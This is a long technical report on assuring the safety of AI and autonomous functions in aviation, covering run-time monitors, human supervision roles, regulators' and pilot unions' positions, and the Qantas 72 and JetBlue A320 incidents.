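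The team also applies a result calculated for failures of the flight computer to errors in the swarm logic, without estimating how often that logic errs. If the logic sent a dangerous trajectory once in 100 hours, coverage would have to be about 0.99999. The design relies on the monitor to check every trajectory, yet none of the three contracts limits where a drone may fly or how close it may come to another. The swarm logic could therefore send two healthy drones towards the same point without breaking any contract.

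The team classifies a collision between drones as catastrophic, with a target of 10⁻⁹, but compares the remaining risk from bad trajectories with the hazardous target of 10⁻⁷. With one dangerous trajectory in 10,000 hours and coverage of 0.9991, the rate would be 9 × 10⁻⁸ per hour, which meets the hazardous target but is 90 times the catastrophic one. The DALs, with one member at B and the swarm logic at D, meet the 2010 minimums for a hazardous condition. A catastrophic condition would require one member at A or two at B, and none below C.

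The design may also react too slowly in the worst case. It must respond before a motor fault tips the drone past 30 degrees, the largest angle from which the team assumes it can recover. For the sample drone, with a worst-case thrust imbalance of 60 newtons, the formula gives a limit of about 93 milliseconds, slightly less than the 100 that the design allows. The motor fault in the scenario probably causes a smaller imbalance, but a safety argument has to cover the worst case.

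### Letting assured parts use unassured information

In the swarm, the assured monitor sends health data to the unassured logic, which is harmless as long as the monitor still checks what comes back. Sending data the other way is more controversial. ASTM restricts the fallback to assured data, so a safety layer may have to ignore useful information and intervene too often. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026), co-written by Sha, who devised Simplex, examines when the safety layer could use unassured data without losing its guarantee. The test case is a self-driving car.

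The car's learned software detects obstacles and lanes and drives the car. An assured layer finds obstacles using laser measurements and simple geometry, and is proven to detect any obstacle tall enough for its distance. If the learned software misses an obstacle, the assured layer brakes. But this layer cannot detect lanes, so it also brakes for a vehicle parked safely in the next lane. *Synergistic Simplex* lets the assured layer use the learned lane detector to decide whether the obstacle is in the car's way.

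Bansal and colleagues derive a rule from a diagram of the dependencies between functions. The assured layer may use a learned function that neither feeds the learned obstacle detector nor depends on it, such as lane detection. It may not use a learned step that cleans up the sensor data before obstacle detection, because one error there could blind both the detector and its safeguard. They leave functions that come after the obstacle detector for future work.

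The guarantee survives in the narrow sense that the car still stops if only the obstacle detector fails. If lane detection fails too, neither design offers a guarantee, but the new one can be considerably worse. Suppose a lane error causes an accident 10% of the time, a missed obstacle causes one 90% of the time without a safety layer, and half of all lane errors also mislead the assured layer. When both learned functions fail, the risk of an accident is 10% with the older design, about 50% with the new one and 91% with no safety layer. Bansal and colleagues call the added risk marginal, which is true only if lane errors seldom mislead the assured layer.

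In simulation, the learned driver on its own hit an undetected obstacle in its lane in all ten runs, while either safety design stopped the car every time. With the obstacle in the next lane, the older design completed the route in one run out of ten and the new one in seven. In a separate simulator, the assured layer reported the obstacle to the planner and let it propose another path before braking, and the car finished 29 of 39 runs. An aircraft could use this exchange too, since the assured layer checks the new path before accepting it. But the exchange would lengthen the delay before the fallback starts, so the switching boundary would have to move outwards.

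Using information from a learned function is harder to justify in an aircraft. The rule treats two functions as independent when neither uses the other's output, even if both use the same sensors. In these tests, a single network detected both lanes and obstacles from the same camera and laser data. Low sun could make that network miss a vehicle and misplace the lane line at the same time. A safety assessment would have to count that as one failure and include it under β in the formula above. In the simulations, the sensors never fail and lane detection is always correct, so they provide no value for β.

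## Keeping a human supervisor as the safeguard

Monitors and proofs protect against the failures that designers anticipated. A pilot who sees the aircraft lining up with a road can recognise the mistake even if nobody wrote a limit for it. Supporters of the fourth position therefore want a person who can judge what the software is doing and overrule it.

### The pilots' unions and EASA

Airline pilots' unions hold this view most firmly. *Safeguarding Pilot Authority as a Cornerstone of Air Transport Safety*, issued by the European Cockpit Association (ECA) in August 2025, describes the pilot as the "safety conscience" of air transport. In ECA's view, pilots resolve ambiguous situations that automation often handles badly, step in when it fails or behaves unpredictably, and have to put safety ahead of the airline's commercial interests. ECA points out that international rules already make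 the pilot-in-command the final authority over the flight.

ECA also lists ways that automation weakens pilots, including over-reliance and the loss of hands-on flying skill. It treats these as reasons to train pilots better and design automation around them, but they also mean that pilots may become a less effective safeguard as the software improves.

In December 2025, ECA and the International Federation of Air Line Pilots' Associations (IFALPA) turned their view into a design rule in *Artificial Intelligence in civil aviation*. Under this rule, an AI system may only present options, along with how it selected them and its confidence in each. The pilot chooses one or none, starts any action, and must be able to override any automation that uses the AI's output. Part of the reason is that if a pilot and a system share a decision, it may be unclear who is liable, and people may then act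 to avoid blame instead of seeking the best outcome.

On EASA's scale this is Level 1B, so the rule excludes autonomous functions. It is also hard to apply when time is short. An aircraft descending at 3.5 m/s is about four seconds from the runway when it passes fifty feet, and nobody can compare options and their confidence figures in that time. The pilot would have to choose earlier, perhaps by deciding at a safe height whether to attempt the landing.

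The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA), the largest pilots' union, mainly wants to keep at least two pilots on the flight deck so that they can check each other. It opposes extended minimum crew operations, in which one pilot flies alone during cruise while the other rests. *RCO Update* (Francis, 2025), ALPA's own account of its campaign, reports that EASA commissioned a two-year risk assessment and concluded that nobody could sufficiently demonstrate that such flights would be as safe as today's. EASA has since shifted part of its rulemaking work on these operations towards "smart cockpits".

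EASA based its conclusion on a lack of evidence, so better evidence could in principle reverse it. ECA's *The Human and the concepts of Extended Minimum Crew Operations* also leaves open a change of position, since it objects that automation has not *yet* matured enough for one pilot. ALPA is less conditional and, as Francis reports, will oppose reduced crews "in all forms".

EASA shares the unions' concern for the person but does not adopt their rule. At Level 2, it lets software decide and act if the person has a "clear and workable" role, covering training, responsibility, alerting, override and recovery. It advises other regulators to ask whether that role is realistic in both normal and abnormal operations. ECA considers even this too permissive. In Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, ECA warns against rules that could be read as giving AI operational authority, "even limited", where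 safety is at stake.

### The reply from developers

Merlin Labs is a start-up developing software that flies existing aircraft. Its chief executive, Matthew George, says in CNN's *AI is learning to fly airplanes and aviation is starting to embrace it* that human error still causes 80% of aviation accidents, and that reducing this error would be worthwhile.

The figure is old, and George overstates what it means. In *Exploring Human Performance Contributions to Safety in Commercial Aviation* (2019), NASA psychologist Jon Holbrook cites a 2001 source for it. That source *implicated* human error in 70% to 80% of civil and military accidents, which is weaker than saying that error caused them. A pilot's mistake may have followed an engine failure or a misleading display. Human error also includes mistakes by mechanics and air traffic controllers, which cockpit software would not remove.

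The share attributed to pilots alone can be much lower. *Pilot Error in Air Carrier Mishaps* (Baker, Qiang and colleagues, 2008) examined 558 reports on American airline mishaps from 1983 to 2002. According to Scientific American's *Cleared for Takeoff*, pilot error caused 180 of them, or 32%. This does not refute the higher figure, because it covers only airlines and a different set of events, but it shows how much the percentage depends on what investigators count.

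The percentage of accidents attributed to human error also leaves out every flight on which a pilot prevented an accident. Holbrook illustrates this with airline jets, which had 388 accidents in 244 million departures between 2007 and 2016. If human error played a part in 80% of the accidents, it played a part in about 310. Another study found that pilots manage an aircraft malfunction on 20% of normal flights, which would be about 49 million flights over the same period.

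Dividing the number of malfunctions by the number of accidents gives a rough break-even point. If software replaced the pilots and eliminated all 310 accidents, but let one malfunction in 157,000 turn into an accident that a pilot would have prevented, the number of accidents would stay the same. Most of the 49 million malfunctions were probably minor, and software could have handled many of them. Holbrook's numbers therefore don't prove that pilots are safer than software, but they do show that the 80% figure can't prove software is safer.

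George told CNN that Merlin wants to put AI alongside pilots and build trust, and he is not proposing to remove them soon. For now, the practical disagreement is about what the pilot should do while the software flies.

### Four roles for the supervisor

Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, argue that a person can intervene only if they understand enough to recognise that something is wrong and have enough control to change it. Without both, the person is responsible but cannot prevent harm, and human control of the system is an illusion. To have both in an aircraft, the supervisor needs some information from outside the function they are judging and an override path that bypasses that function.

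The details depend on the supervisor's role. The table sets out what a designer would need to provide in each case.

| What the architecture must supply | Authorising each action | Watching with a veto | Taking over when alerted | Supervising several aircraft from the ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independent information | The original reason for the action, such as the controller's own words | A continuous position from another sensor | A summary of the situation that the person can absorb quickly | A second source on each aircraft |
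| Override path | An assured gate that blocks unapproved commands | A disconnect that works whatever the function is doing | A disconnect, and an aircraft the person can fly from that moment | Commands that go straight to assured flight control |
| Alerts | Notice that a request is waiting, with a deadline | An announcement before each major action | A warning from a separate monitor, with time to respond | The same warning, ranked against those from other aircraft |
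| Communication link | On-board wiring | On-board wiring | On-board wiring, or radio if the person is remote | Radio in both directions, with a known delay |
| Behaviour if the person or link fails | The action does not happen | A fallback starts if the person stops responding | A fallback starts at a fixed deadline | Each aircraft follows an assured lost-link plan |

**Authorising each action.** In May 2026, CNN described a test flight in which Merlin's software flew a Cessna Caravan over Rhode Island. The software listened to a mock air traffic controller and replied by radio in a synthetic voice. When the test pilot, Matt Diamond, said "Authorize", the aircraft began turning to a new course.

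If a controller asks for a heading of 140 degrees and the software transcribes it as 240, a pilot who heard the controller can reject the turn, but one who sees only the transcript cannot detect the error. If the same speech recogniser also processes the pilot's reply, a single fault could make it misinterpret the heading and then mistake some other remark for approval. A designer could avoid this with a physical button connected to an assured gate. The gate would tie each approval to one command, such as a turn to heading 140, and the approval would expire after a few seconds. CNN does not describe how Merlin's system guards against such errors or how Diamond could have taken back control.

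If the pilot does not respond, the aircraft keeps its present course, which is dangerous when that course leads into a hillside. Requiring the pilot's authorisation therefore protects against wrong actions but not against a failure to act, so the aircraft still needs a terrain monitor.

In the safety calculation, authorisation lowers the rate at which the function's dangerous errors reach the aircraft. If that rate is one in 10,000 hours and the pilot rejects nine dangerous requests in ten, it falls to one in 100,000. To meet the target for a hazardous failure condition, the monitor and fallback could then let through one error in 100 instead of one in 1,000. But the errors that get past the pilot may be the hardest for the monitor to detect, because a wrong heading that seems plausible to the pilot can also be within every limit the monitor checks.

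**Watching with a veto.** Later in the same flight, Merlin's software flew the final approach and kept adjusting the controls in a slight crosswind until touchdown. No pilot could approve each correction, so Diamond could only watch and intervene if something went wrong.

A human supervisor can improve monitor coverage by noticing failures that the automatic monitor misses. If the monitor detects 99% of dangerous failures and the supervisor catches half of the rest in time, coverage rises to 99.5%. To do this, the supervisor needs a separate source of information. In the fog landing, the pilot cannot see the runway when the camera is most likely to misplace it. If the cockpit display also uses the network's estimate, it will show the aircraft on the centreline when the aircraft is actually thirty metres to the left. A display based on satellite navigation or a radio beam from the airport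 would give the pilot a reason to intervene.

The disconnect should not depend on the computer that runs the network. Conventional flight control must also keep working when the network's commands stop, so that the pilot can still fly the aircraft.

When a system proceeds unless the pilot vetoes its action, the software cannot distinguish a pilot who has fainted from one who is satisfied, because neither responds. A second pilot would notice that the first had fainted, which is one practical argument for ALPA's rule. With a single pilot, the system could prompt for a response at intervals and start a go-around if none came. The last prompt would have to come before the final seconds of the landing, because a prompt during them would distract the pilot.

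A supervisor who only has to take over when alerted may be doing something else until a warning sounds. If the monitor misses a failure, there is no warning, so the supervisor adds nothing to the monitor's coverage and serves only as a fallback for failures the monitor detects.

The alert has to come early enough for the person to understand it and act. In the altitude example, an automatic fallback with a one-second delay had to start 25.3 m above the floor. If a pilot needed ten seconds more, the alert would have to come at 95.3 m. Alerting that early causes more false alarms, and a drone inspecting something 50 m above the floor would set off the alert just by doing its job.

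A designer can use both thresholds, so that the system alerts the pilot at 95.3 m and starts the automatic fallback at 25.3 m if the aircraft is still descending. This gives the pilot a chance to solve the problem with a gentler manoeuvre, but the guarantee does not depend on the pilot's response. Without an automatic fallback, the guarantee depends entirely on whether people respond in time, and the evidence for that has to come from experiments and accidents.

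**Supervising several aircraft from the ground.** One person might supervise ten drones, each of which raises an alert once every five hours. If each alert takes three minutes to handle, the supervisor is busy for six minutes in every hour, so roughly one alert in ten arrives while the supervisor is handling another. With thirty drones, about three in ten would.

Even these figures are optimistic, because they assume that alerts arrive independently. A thunderstorm or satellite navigation outage could affect all ten drones at once, and the last would then wait 27 minutes for attention. Software can put the most urgent alert first, but a ranking error could hide the one drone that needs help, so the designer has to assure that software as well.

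The radio link also limits how much protection a supervisor can provide. If the link works 99.9% of the time, the supervisor can't reach the aircraft for one alert in 1,000. If the function fails dangerously once in 10,000 hours, a failure will coincide with a lost link once in 10 million hours. That is the entire rate allowed for a hazardous failure condition, before counting any other cause. The rate would be higher if the same electrical fault could disturb the function and cut off the radio.

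Each aircraft therefore needs a lost-link plan that it can carry out alone, such as returning along a route already checked for terrain. The plan must suit the phase of flight, since turning back is reasonable in cruise but not when the aircraft is just above a runway. It must also work when the autonomous function has failed, so the supervisor supplements the on-board fallback but cannot replace it.

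A ground supervisor who handles one alert after another may also fail to notice that forty flights had the same minor fault. Gaube and colleagues distinguish real-time oversight from systemic oversight, in which developers look for patterns across many uses and redesign or retrain the system. A fleet operator would need to assign both kinds of oversight.

### Why a person is not an ordinary component

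In a fault tree, engineers can join two independent safeguards with an AND gate, which means an accident happens only if both fail. They then multiply the two failure probabilities. If the function fails once in 10,000 hours and the supervisor fails to correct one in 100 of those failures, the result is one accident in a million hours.

The multiplication is wrong if the thing that misleads the function also misleads the person. Suppose that this happens in one failure out of ten, perhaps because both depend on the same position sensor. The rate becomes

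10⁻⁴ × (0.1 + 0.9 × 0.01) = 1.09 × 10⁻⁵ per hour

or about eleven times higher. As with a monitor, a lower error rate in the other nine cases would hardly help.

The figure of one in 100 is doubtful in any case. A person's chance of failing, unlike a hardware part's, changes with fatigue, workload, practice and the clarity of the warning. It may also depend on how reliable the autonomous function is, because a pilot who has watched a thousand faultless landings may watch the next one less closely. Improving the software can therefore make the supervisor less reliable, but an AND gate treats the two as independent.

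A supervisor may also reject a correct action, as when a pilot distrusts a sound landing and pulls up into nearby traffic. Adding a person can therefore increase the total risk, and the fault tree needs a separate branch for such interventions. Gaube and colleagues judge oversight by whether it makes harm rarer and less severe, and warn that overseers can introduce errors of their own.

The same person may also appear in several places in the tree. An assessor might credit the pilot with handling an engine fire on one branch and a bad position estimate on another. If an electrical fault causes both, the pilot has to deal with them together, and crediting the pilot separately for each overstates the protection.

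A second pilot reduces some of these problems, particularly incapacitation and simple slips. But two pilots in one cockpit share the same displays, the same view and often the same training, so they may make the same mistake. ALPA's case for cross-checking is a good reason to keep both pilots, but it doesn't justify estimating the chance that both err by squaring one pilot's error rate.

This helps explain why the FAA declines to put a probability on crew error and instead asks the maker to verify the whole task. For the fog landing, the maker would state which warning the pilot receives, what independent evidence the display shows, how many seconds remain and what the pilot must do. Trials would then have to show that ordinary crews can do it. If they can't, the maker has to change the design, for example by adding an automatic go-around.

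### Remote and delegated oversight

EASA's June proposal, Proposed Issue 03, extends these questions to Level 3. *When the Co-Pilot Is an Algorithm* (2026), an essay on its opening chapters, describes two new forms of supervision. In *remote oversight*, a person intervenes only when the system raises an alert. In *delegated oversight*, an independent machine, the "operational oversight system", monitors the system in place of a person. The proposal is exploratory and does not bind manufacturers.

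A remote supervisor must take over when alerted and depends on a radio link to do so, so the manufacturer would need strong evidence that the monitor works and a lost-link plan for every phase of flight. Assigning one remote operator to each aircraft would prevent alerts from different aircraft from queuing, but would also remove much of the economic reason for moving the operator to the ground.

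Delegating oversight to a machine avoids radio-link delays and human fatigue. If the machine checks stated limits and triggers a fallback, it is a monitor in a run-time assurance architecture, and engineers can assure it by the methods used for monitors. But it then protects only against failures that somebody listed, and lacks a human supervisor's main advantage, the ability to recognise unforeseen trouble. A machine meant to do that would probably need machine learning, and the maker would have to prove two learned functions safe instead of one. The second would also have to make different mistakes from the first, which separate hardware alone cannot ensure.

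The essay presents both forms as ways of meeting Article 14 of the European Union's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight of high-risk systems. But Gaube and colleagues read Article 14 as requiring oversight by natural persons, and they define oversight as a human activity. On that reading, a machine could assist the human overseer but not replace one. EASA might answer that people still oversee the machine when they design it, set its limits and review its record, although none of them could intervene during a particular landing.

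Delegated oversight is incompatible with the position of the unions ECA and IFALPA, which want a human to have the final say in every decision. Their concern about liability also becomes more pressing when no pilot or operator is involved. EASA says regulators should ask applicants who remains responsible for a decision under advanced automation.

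## Whether monitors catch the failures that matter

A monitor protects an aircraft only from the failures it detects in time. It can miss a failure and leave a dangerous function in control, or raise a false alarm and take control away from a function that was working. Missed detections and false alarms need separate figures, because a monitor that never raised an alarm would be right on almost every flight but would miss every failure.

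A monitor's error rate depends largely on what it checks. Comparing the aircraft's state with a limit is easiest. Comparing the autonomous function's perception with another source is harder, and recognising an input unlike the training data is harder still.

### From measured limits to unfamiliar images

A monitor's task can be as simple as checking a speed limit. *Toward Runtime Assurance of Complex Systems with AI Components*, by He, Schumann and Yu, requires an aircraft that steers itself along a runway to roll forwards at less than 5 m/s. The monitor compares the front wheel's speed with that limit. The rule applies only in taxi mode, because otherwise every take-off would set off the alarm. Engineers can assure the wheel sensor and agree on the limit without knowing anything about the network that steers the aircraft.

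The second task needs another source of the same information, and two correct sources never agree exactly. Airliners broadcast their positions by radio through a system called ADS-B. The reports are precise, but a faulty or malicious transmitter can send false ones. Torens, Nagarajan and colleagues, in *Certification Aspects of Runtime Assurance for Urban Air Mobility*, describe how a collision-avoidance system has to validate each report with a second sensor that measures the other aircraft's position. The two positions must agree to within a quarter of a nautical mile (463 m) in distance and 200 feet in altitude. The measurements must be taken within 250 milliseconds of each other, and the system has to repeat the check every ten seconds.

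The distance tolerance allows for six permitted errors, including the position errors of both aircraft and the delays in processing. The standard combines them as the square root of the sum of their squares:

√(185² + 185² + 69² + 77² + 185² + 145²) ≈ 367 m

The actual tolerance accepts a false report that places the other aircraft 400 m closer or further away than it is, but a much tighter tolerance would reject many true reports. Bearing helps less as the aircraft approach each other, because a position error e at a distance r can make the two bearings differ by arctan(e/(r − e)), which is 0.8 degrees at 14 nautical miles and 14 degrees at 1 nautical mile.

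False alarms are dangerous here too, because the aircraft may manoeuvre automatically only against ADS-B reports that have passed the check. Wrongly rejecting a true report could stop it from turning away from real traffic. A disagreement between two sources shows that at least one is wrong, but not which.

The third task, out-of-distribution detection, is to detect whether an input differs from the training data, and the monitor may have no limit or second source to check against. It might compare the image itself with the training examples or look for unusual activity inside the network. But difference from the training data has no natural unit and is only loosely related to danger, since a network may handle a strange image well and misjudge an ordinary one. The GE researchers could not say what should count as abnormal for their runway-alignment filter.

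False alarms also accumulate quickly. A detector that wrongly rejects one normal image in 1,000 would raise 36 false alarms an hour with a camera that takes ten images a second. Waiting for twenty rejections in a row before acting would remove nearly all of them if the errors were independent, but consecutive images are almost identical, so one odd patch of tarmac might cause all twenty. The wait also takes two seconds, during which an aircraft sinking at 3.5 m/s descends seven metres.

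### Steering along a runway centreline

Engineers have tried all three kinds of check on networks that steer an aircraft along a runway centreline. According to the Assured Autonomy Tools Portal, Collins Aerospace gave an early demonstration in 2020, building its monitors around Boeing's Deep Taxi platform with support from the US defence research agency DARPA. The network estimated the aircraft's position from camera images, and the monitors had to keep the aircraft on the runway without stopping it unnecessarily.

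Three of the monitors estimated the sideways distance from the centreline by conventional means. The preferred one added up velocity measurements from satellite navigation. Another detected the painted line in camera images with hand-written edge detection. The last added up acceleration measurements and was used only when the other two were unavailable, because its errors grow fastest. For example, a constant error of 0.01 m/s² in measured acceleration produces a position error of 4.5 m after 30 seconds and 18 m after a minute. A selector used whichever estimate had the highest confidence.

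From that estimate, a contingency manager predicted where the aircraft would come to rest if it braked, and ordered it to continue at normal speed, slow down or stop. Halving the speed cuts the braking distance to a quarter, and gives the network time to recover or the monitor time to become more certain. A fourth monitor did the out-of-distribution check, which tested whether the camera image was representative of the training data. Collins used it only to decide when the aircraft could resume after slowing or stopping. The system therefore didn't rely on its least certain check to detect danger, though a wrong result could still return control to the network too early.

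To produce failures, the engineers deliberately trained networks badly. They trained one only on morning images and had it steer at four in the afternoon, and trained another only on afternoon images and had it steer at noon. Both times the monitors intervened and kept the aircraft safe. Collins gave no count of missed detections or false alarms, so the demonstration shows that the architecture can work but not how often it does. Badly trained networks also fail obviously, so searching for failures of the intended network would be a harder test. *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System* describes such a search for Boeing's centreline tracker.

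The monitors were also less independent than they appeared. The camera-based estimate could reset the satellite-based one, and the better of those two supplied the starting point for the acceleration-based one. If the edge detector mistook a line of fresh tar for the centreline, it could pass the same error to all three estimates. More fundamentally, Collins itself questioned whether engineers can always define a monitor and fallback that are simpler to verify than the network.

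In 2022, He and colleagues from NASA and Boeing first looked for the conditions in which a centreline network fails, then designed monitors to recognise them. In a flight simulator, an analysis program varied the aircraft's starting position and heading, concentrating on cases near the border between success and failure. A run counted as a failure if the aircraft strayed further from the centreline than a set limit. Almost no runs succeeded with a limit of 30 feet, and about half did with 40 feet. A large enough limit let every run succeed, but might also have let the aircraft leave the runway.

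The success rate depended heavily on the time of day, and with the 40-foot limit it was satisfactory only from about 9 a.m. to 1 p.m. The early images were darker than any in the training data, and by 3 p.m. the aircraft's shadow had moved into view. The effect of an insect or dirt on the lens, which the team simulated with a black square, was less predictable. It made no difference in many parts of the image but could make the system fail near the horizon or close to the front wheel.

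The NASA design compares the position of a spot on the lens with a map of the risky regions, and raises an alarm only if the risk is high and the spot persists. A monitor that shut the network down for every spot would raise many false alarms. The design is an ingenious way to turn an unfamiliar image into something measurable, but it lacks one of the main advantages of run-time assurance. A limit on the aircraft's position stays valid for any network, but the map depends on how developers trained the network, so they would have to redraw it after retraining.

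Some of the team's other checks depend on the network they are supposed to monitor. One raises an alarm if the heading error stays above 10 degrees for about ten seconds, so that brief disturbances don't trigger it. At 5 m/s, an aircraft pointing 10 degrees off course moves nearly 9 m sideways in that time, and one pointing 20 degrees off moves 17 m, well beyond the 40-foot (12 m) limit. The heading error also comes from the network's own output, so the alarm would never sound if the network wrongly estimated that the aircraft was pointing straight down the runway. He and colleagues note that a more realistic study would add satellite positioning and runway maps.

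A year later, *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System* (He and Schumann) added a second network that performed worse overall but was less sensitive to dirt. The monitor could switch to this network when dirt covered a critical part of the lens, and to an assured fallback if neither network was suitable. The monitor's verdict that the selected network is safe rests on how that network performed in simulation under similar conditions, so the paper overstates the verdict by calling it an assured result. Neither NASA paper reports the monitor's missed detections or false alarms, and the success rates above describe only the network.

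The driving simulations by Bansal and colleagues allow separate counts of misses and false alarms. Their older safety design missed no obstacle in ten runs, but in nine runs out of ten a harmless obstacle in the next lane kept the car from finishing. Ten runs without a miss are weak evidence of reliability, since a safeguard that failed in a quarter of runs would still have about a 6% chance of getting through ten without a miss.

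### Who checks the monitor

A monitor is software too, and a mistake in it may stay hidden until the day it is needed. Engineers can reduce the risk by writing its rules in a specification language, a small formal language for stating what must be true, and letting a compiler produce the code. Schirmer, Torens and colleagues, in *A Hierarchy of Monitoring Properties for Autonomous Systems*, give the rule that an aircraft must reach 600 feet within 40 seconds of a take-off command:

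□((cmd = takeoff) → ◇[0,40](alt ≥ 600))

The square means "always", the arrow means "if … then", and the diamond means "at some moment in the next 40 seconds". An assessor can check this line against the written requirement much more easily than several pages of code. The notation also makes it visible that an aircraft that stops climbing after five seconds has not yet broken the rule, so a monitor that checks only this rule could give no warning for another 35 seconds.

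NASA uses a language called Copilot to write monitors for experimental drones and rovers. It treats each measurement as a stream with one value per time step. One Copilot monitor checks whether a drone is staying "well clear" of another aircraft. Let **s** be the horizontal position of one relative to the other, and **v** their relative velocity. If both keep flying straight, the time to their closest approach and the distance between them at that moment are

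t = −(**s**·**v**)/(**v**·**v**) and d = |**s** + t**v**|

An alarm requires both a horizontal condition and a similar vertical one. The horizontal condition holds if the aircraft are already within a chosen horizontal distance D of each other, or if their closest approach is still to come, will occur within a chosen time T, and will bring them within D. Suppose D is 1,200 m and T is 35 seconds. If traffic is 4,000 m ahead and 300 m to one side, and keeps closing at 100 m/s, its closest approach will be in 40 seconds, at a distance of 300 m. The horizontal condition will therefore become true in five seconds.

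The Copilot compiler turns such a specification into a program in C, a language common in flight software. The program runs once per time step and uses a fixed amount of memory. To average the last five readings, for example, it stores five numbers and overwrites the oldest. Because the compiler might contain errors, *Trustworthy Runtime Verification via Bisimulation (Extended Experience Report)* (Scott, Perez and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that checks the compiler's output each time the compiler runs.

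A bisimulation is a proof that two systems behave the same way at every step. The tool first proves that the specification and the C program start in matching states. It then proves that from any pair of matching states, if both receive the same input, one time step leads to another matching pair. It also proves that both raise the same alarms with the same data. Since the starting states match and every step preserves the match, the two agree for a flight of any length. The tool also proves either that the program cannot crash or that it crashes only where the specification has no defined result.

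For a thermostat that averages five readings, the tool breaks the time step into 44 small claims, which an automatic solver proves. The solver proved the main claim for the well-clear monitor in less than a second. While developing the tool, Scott and colleagues found several errors in Copilot, including a function that should return zero for an input of zero but returned one in the C version. Engineers at NASA's Langley Research Center have since flown drones with verified monitors that warn of dangerous mode changes, such as switching to autopilot without a satellite signal.

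The proof covers the C program in a form with almost no optimisation, so engineers must trust the compiler that produces the final machine code. It shows that both versions perform the same decimal arithmetic in the same order, but not that the result is accurate. It does not cover the code that responds to an alarm, for instance by selecting the fallback.

The proof shows that the code matches the specification, but not that the specification is right. Scott and colleagues call these two tasks verification and validation, and their tool does only verification. In the well-clear monitor, for example, the rest of the flight software supplies D and T, and the proof holds for any values, including ones that trigger the alarm too late.

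### Qantas flight 72

On 7 October 2008, the flight-control computers of a Qantas Airbus A330 pushed its nose down in cruise in response to a false measurement that looked valid. The Australian Transport Safety Bureau's *In-flight upset* (2011) describes the accident. The aircraft had three units that measured, among other things, its angle of attack, the angle at which the wing meets the air. One unit began to send brief false values, or spikes. Two minutes later, the computers responded to them with a nose-down command that lasted less than two seconds. The sudden movement threw almost everyone not wearing a seat belt to the ceiling. At least 119 of the 315 people on board were injured, 12 of them seriously.

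The faulty unit's self-test was the first check to fail. The unit had sometimes put one measurement's label on another's value, as if sending an altitude labelled as an angle. None of its built-in tests checked for that kind of error in the air data, so it marked the angles as valid.

The flight-control computers could still catch the error, because the other two units were working normally. The computers compared all three values and, if they agreed, used the average of the first two. If one of those two differed greatly from the others, the computers ignored the new readings and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single spike and for most series of spikes. But when a second spike came 1.2 seconds after the first, just as the stored value expired, the false angle could enter the calculation.

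The aircraft therefore compared data from redundant sensors, which the first version of the Boeing 737 MAX's automatic trim function did not do. It had correct data, but the rule for comparing the sensors was faulty. A proof that the code matched its specification would not have helped, because the limitation was in the design. Airbus developed the system in 1991 and 1992 using peer review, a safety assessment, simulation and testing, but nobody fully considered frequent data spikes from one unit.

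The system met the usual safety target. The ATSB classed the effect as hazardous, for which the target is 10⁻⁷ per flight hour, and this was the only known case in over 28 million flight hours, or about 3.6 × 10⁻⁸ per hour. Airbus redesigned the algorithm so that incorrect data from any one measuring unit no longer affects it, according to the ATSB's safety-issue record (2011). The units' manufacturer improved their self-test.

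### The A320 event of October 2025

On 30 October 2025, a JetBlue A320 pitched down in smooth air at 35,000 feet. It lost only about 100 feet, but four flight attendants and 18 passengers suffered minor injuries, and the crew diverted to Tampa. These facts come from the US National Transportation Safety Board's account, as reproduced by the independent site NTSB Reports (2025). *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French investigation bureau BEA, reports that the pitch-down lasted four to five seconds before the autopilot corrected it.

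The suspected source was the elevator aileron computers (ELACs), which control the surfaces that pitch and roll the aircraft. Four weeks later, Airbus told airlines in *Removal of ELAC B L104* (2025) that the ELAC B version of the computer was vulnerable to solar flares when it ran L104 software. In the worst case, the elevators could move without a command and overload the aircraft's structure. The same hardware was not affected when it ran earlier software.

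*Are software upsets really a cosmic mystery?* (Daniels, 2026) explains how software can make a computer sensitive to radiation. A high-energy particle can flip a bit in memory or in the processor, changing a 0 to a 1 or the reverse. Airliners rarely use radiation-hardened chips, which are bigger, heavier and slower. Their main protection is to have several channels do the same calculation and compare results. Software can add further protection. Daniels, who helped write DO-178C, worked on the A380's landing-gear software, which kept three copies of all critical data, one with every bit flipped. If a particle corrupted one copy, the software could detect the change and restore the value from another.

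Investigators have not established which check failed on the JetBlue flight. Daniels guesses that L104 introduced a function that the other channels did not cross-check and that had too little protection in software. The BEA thinks the pitch-down probably occurred while control was passing from one ELAC to another. If so, the aircraft may have detected the fault but not switched computers quickly or smoothly enough to prevent the injuries. The NTSB has described the software design only as a possible contributing factor. FlightGlobal's *A320 grounding linked to software update* reports that Airbus designed the update to protect against loss of control, so the update may have weakened an existing safeguard while adding a new one.

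On 28 November, before the cause was established, EASA and the FAA ordered airlines to remove L104 from affected aircraft before their next passenger flight. Airlines could load the previous software, L103+, or, where an aircraft or computer did not allow that, replace both ELACs. The recall covered around 6,000 aircraft worldwide (ch-aviation, *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*). The FAA estimated in *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus SAS Airplanes* (2026) that about 550 American aircraft might need the change, at three hours of labour each. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive AD No.: 2026-0134* (2026), issued in July, keeps the ban on L104 but lets airlines install other approved ELACs as well as the L103+ version.

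A bit flip also invalidates the kind of proof that Scott and colleagues produce, because the proof assumes that memory still holds whatever the program last stored there. Even a monitor with perfect code therefore needs protection against faults in its hardware. That protection may include a second channel that checks the first.

### Diverse sensors, wider margins and narrower conditions

Engineers who favour run-time assurance do not expect one monitor to catch everything. They combine sensors that fail in different ways, set limits early enough to allow for errors, and restrict the operational design domain to conditions in which the monitors work.

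Diverse sensors are the best protection against a fault in one source, such as glare that blinds a camera but does not affect satellite navigation. They would not have prevented the Qantas 72 accident, where two good readings were already available. The logic that combines sensor readings is a common point of failure and needs at least as much scrutiny as the sensors. Engineers should test it with repeated, intermittent and badly timed faults as well as with a sensor that stops working.

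Wider margins let a monitor catch early some failures it would otherwise miss. If an aircraft must stay within 40 feet of the centreline, a monitor that acts at 25 feet leaves room to brake even if its position estimate is off by several feet. Wider margins also cause more false alarms, and they do not help if the monitor measures position from the wrong line.

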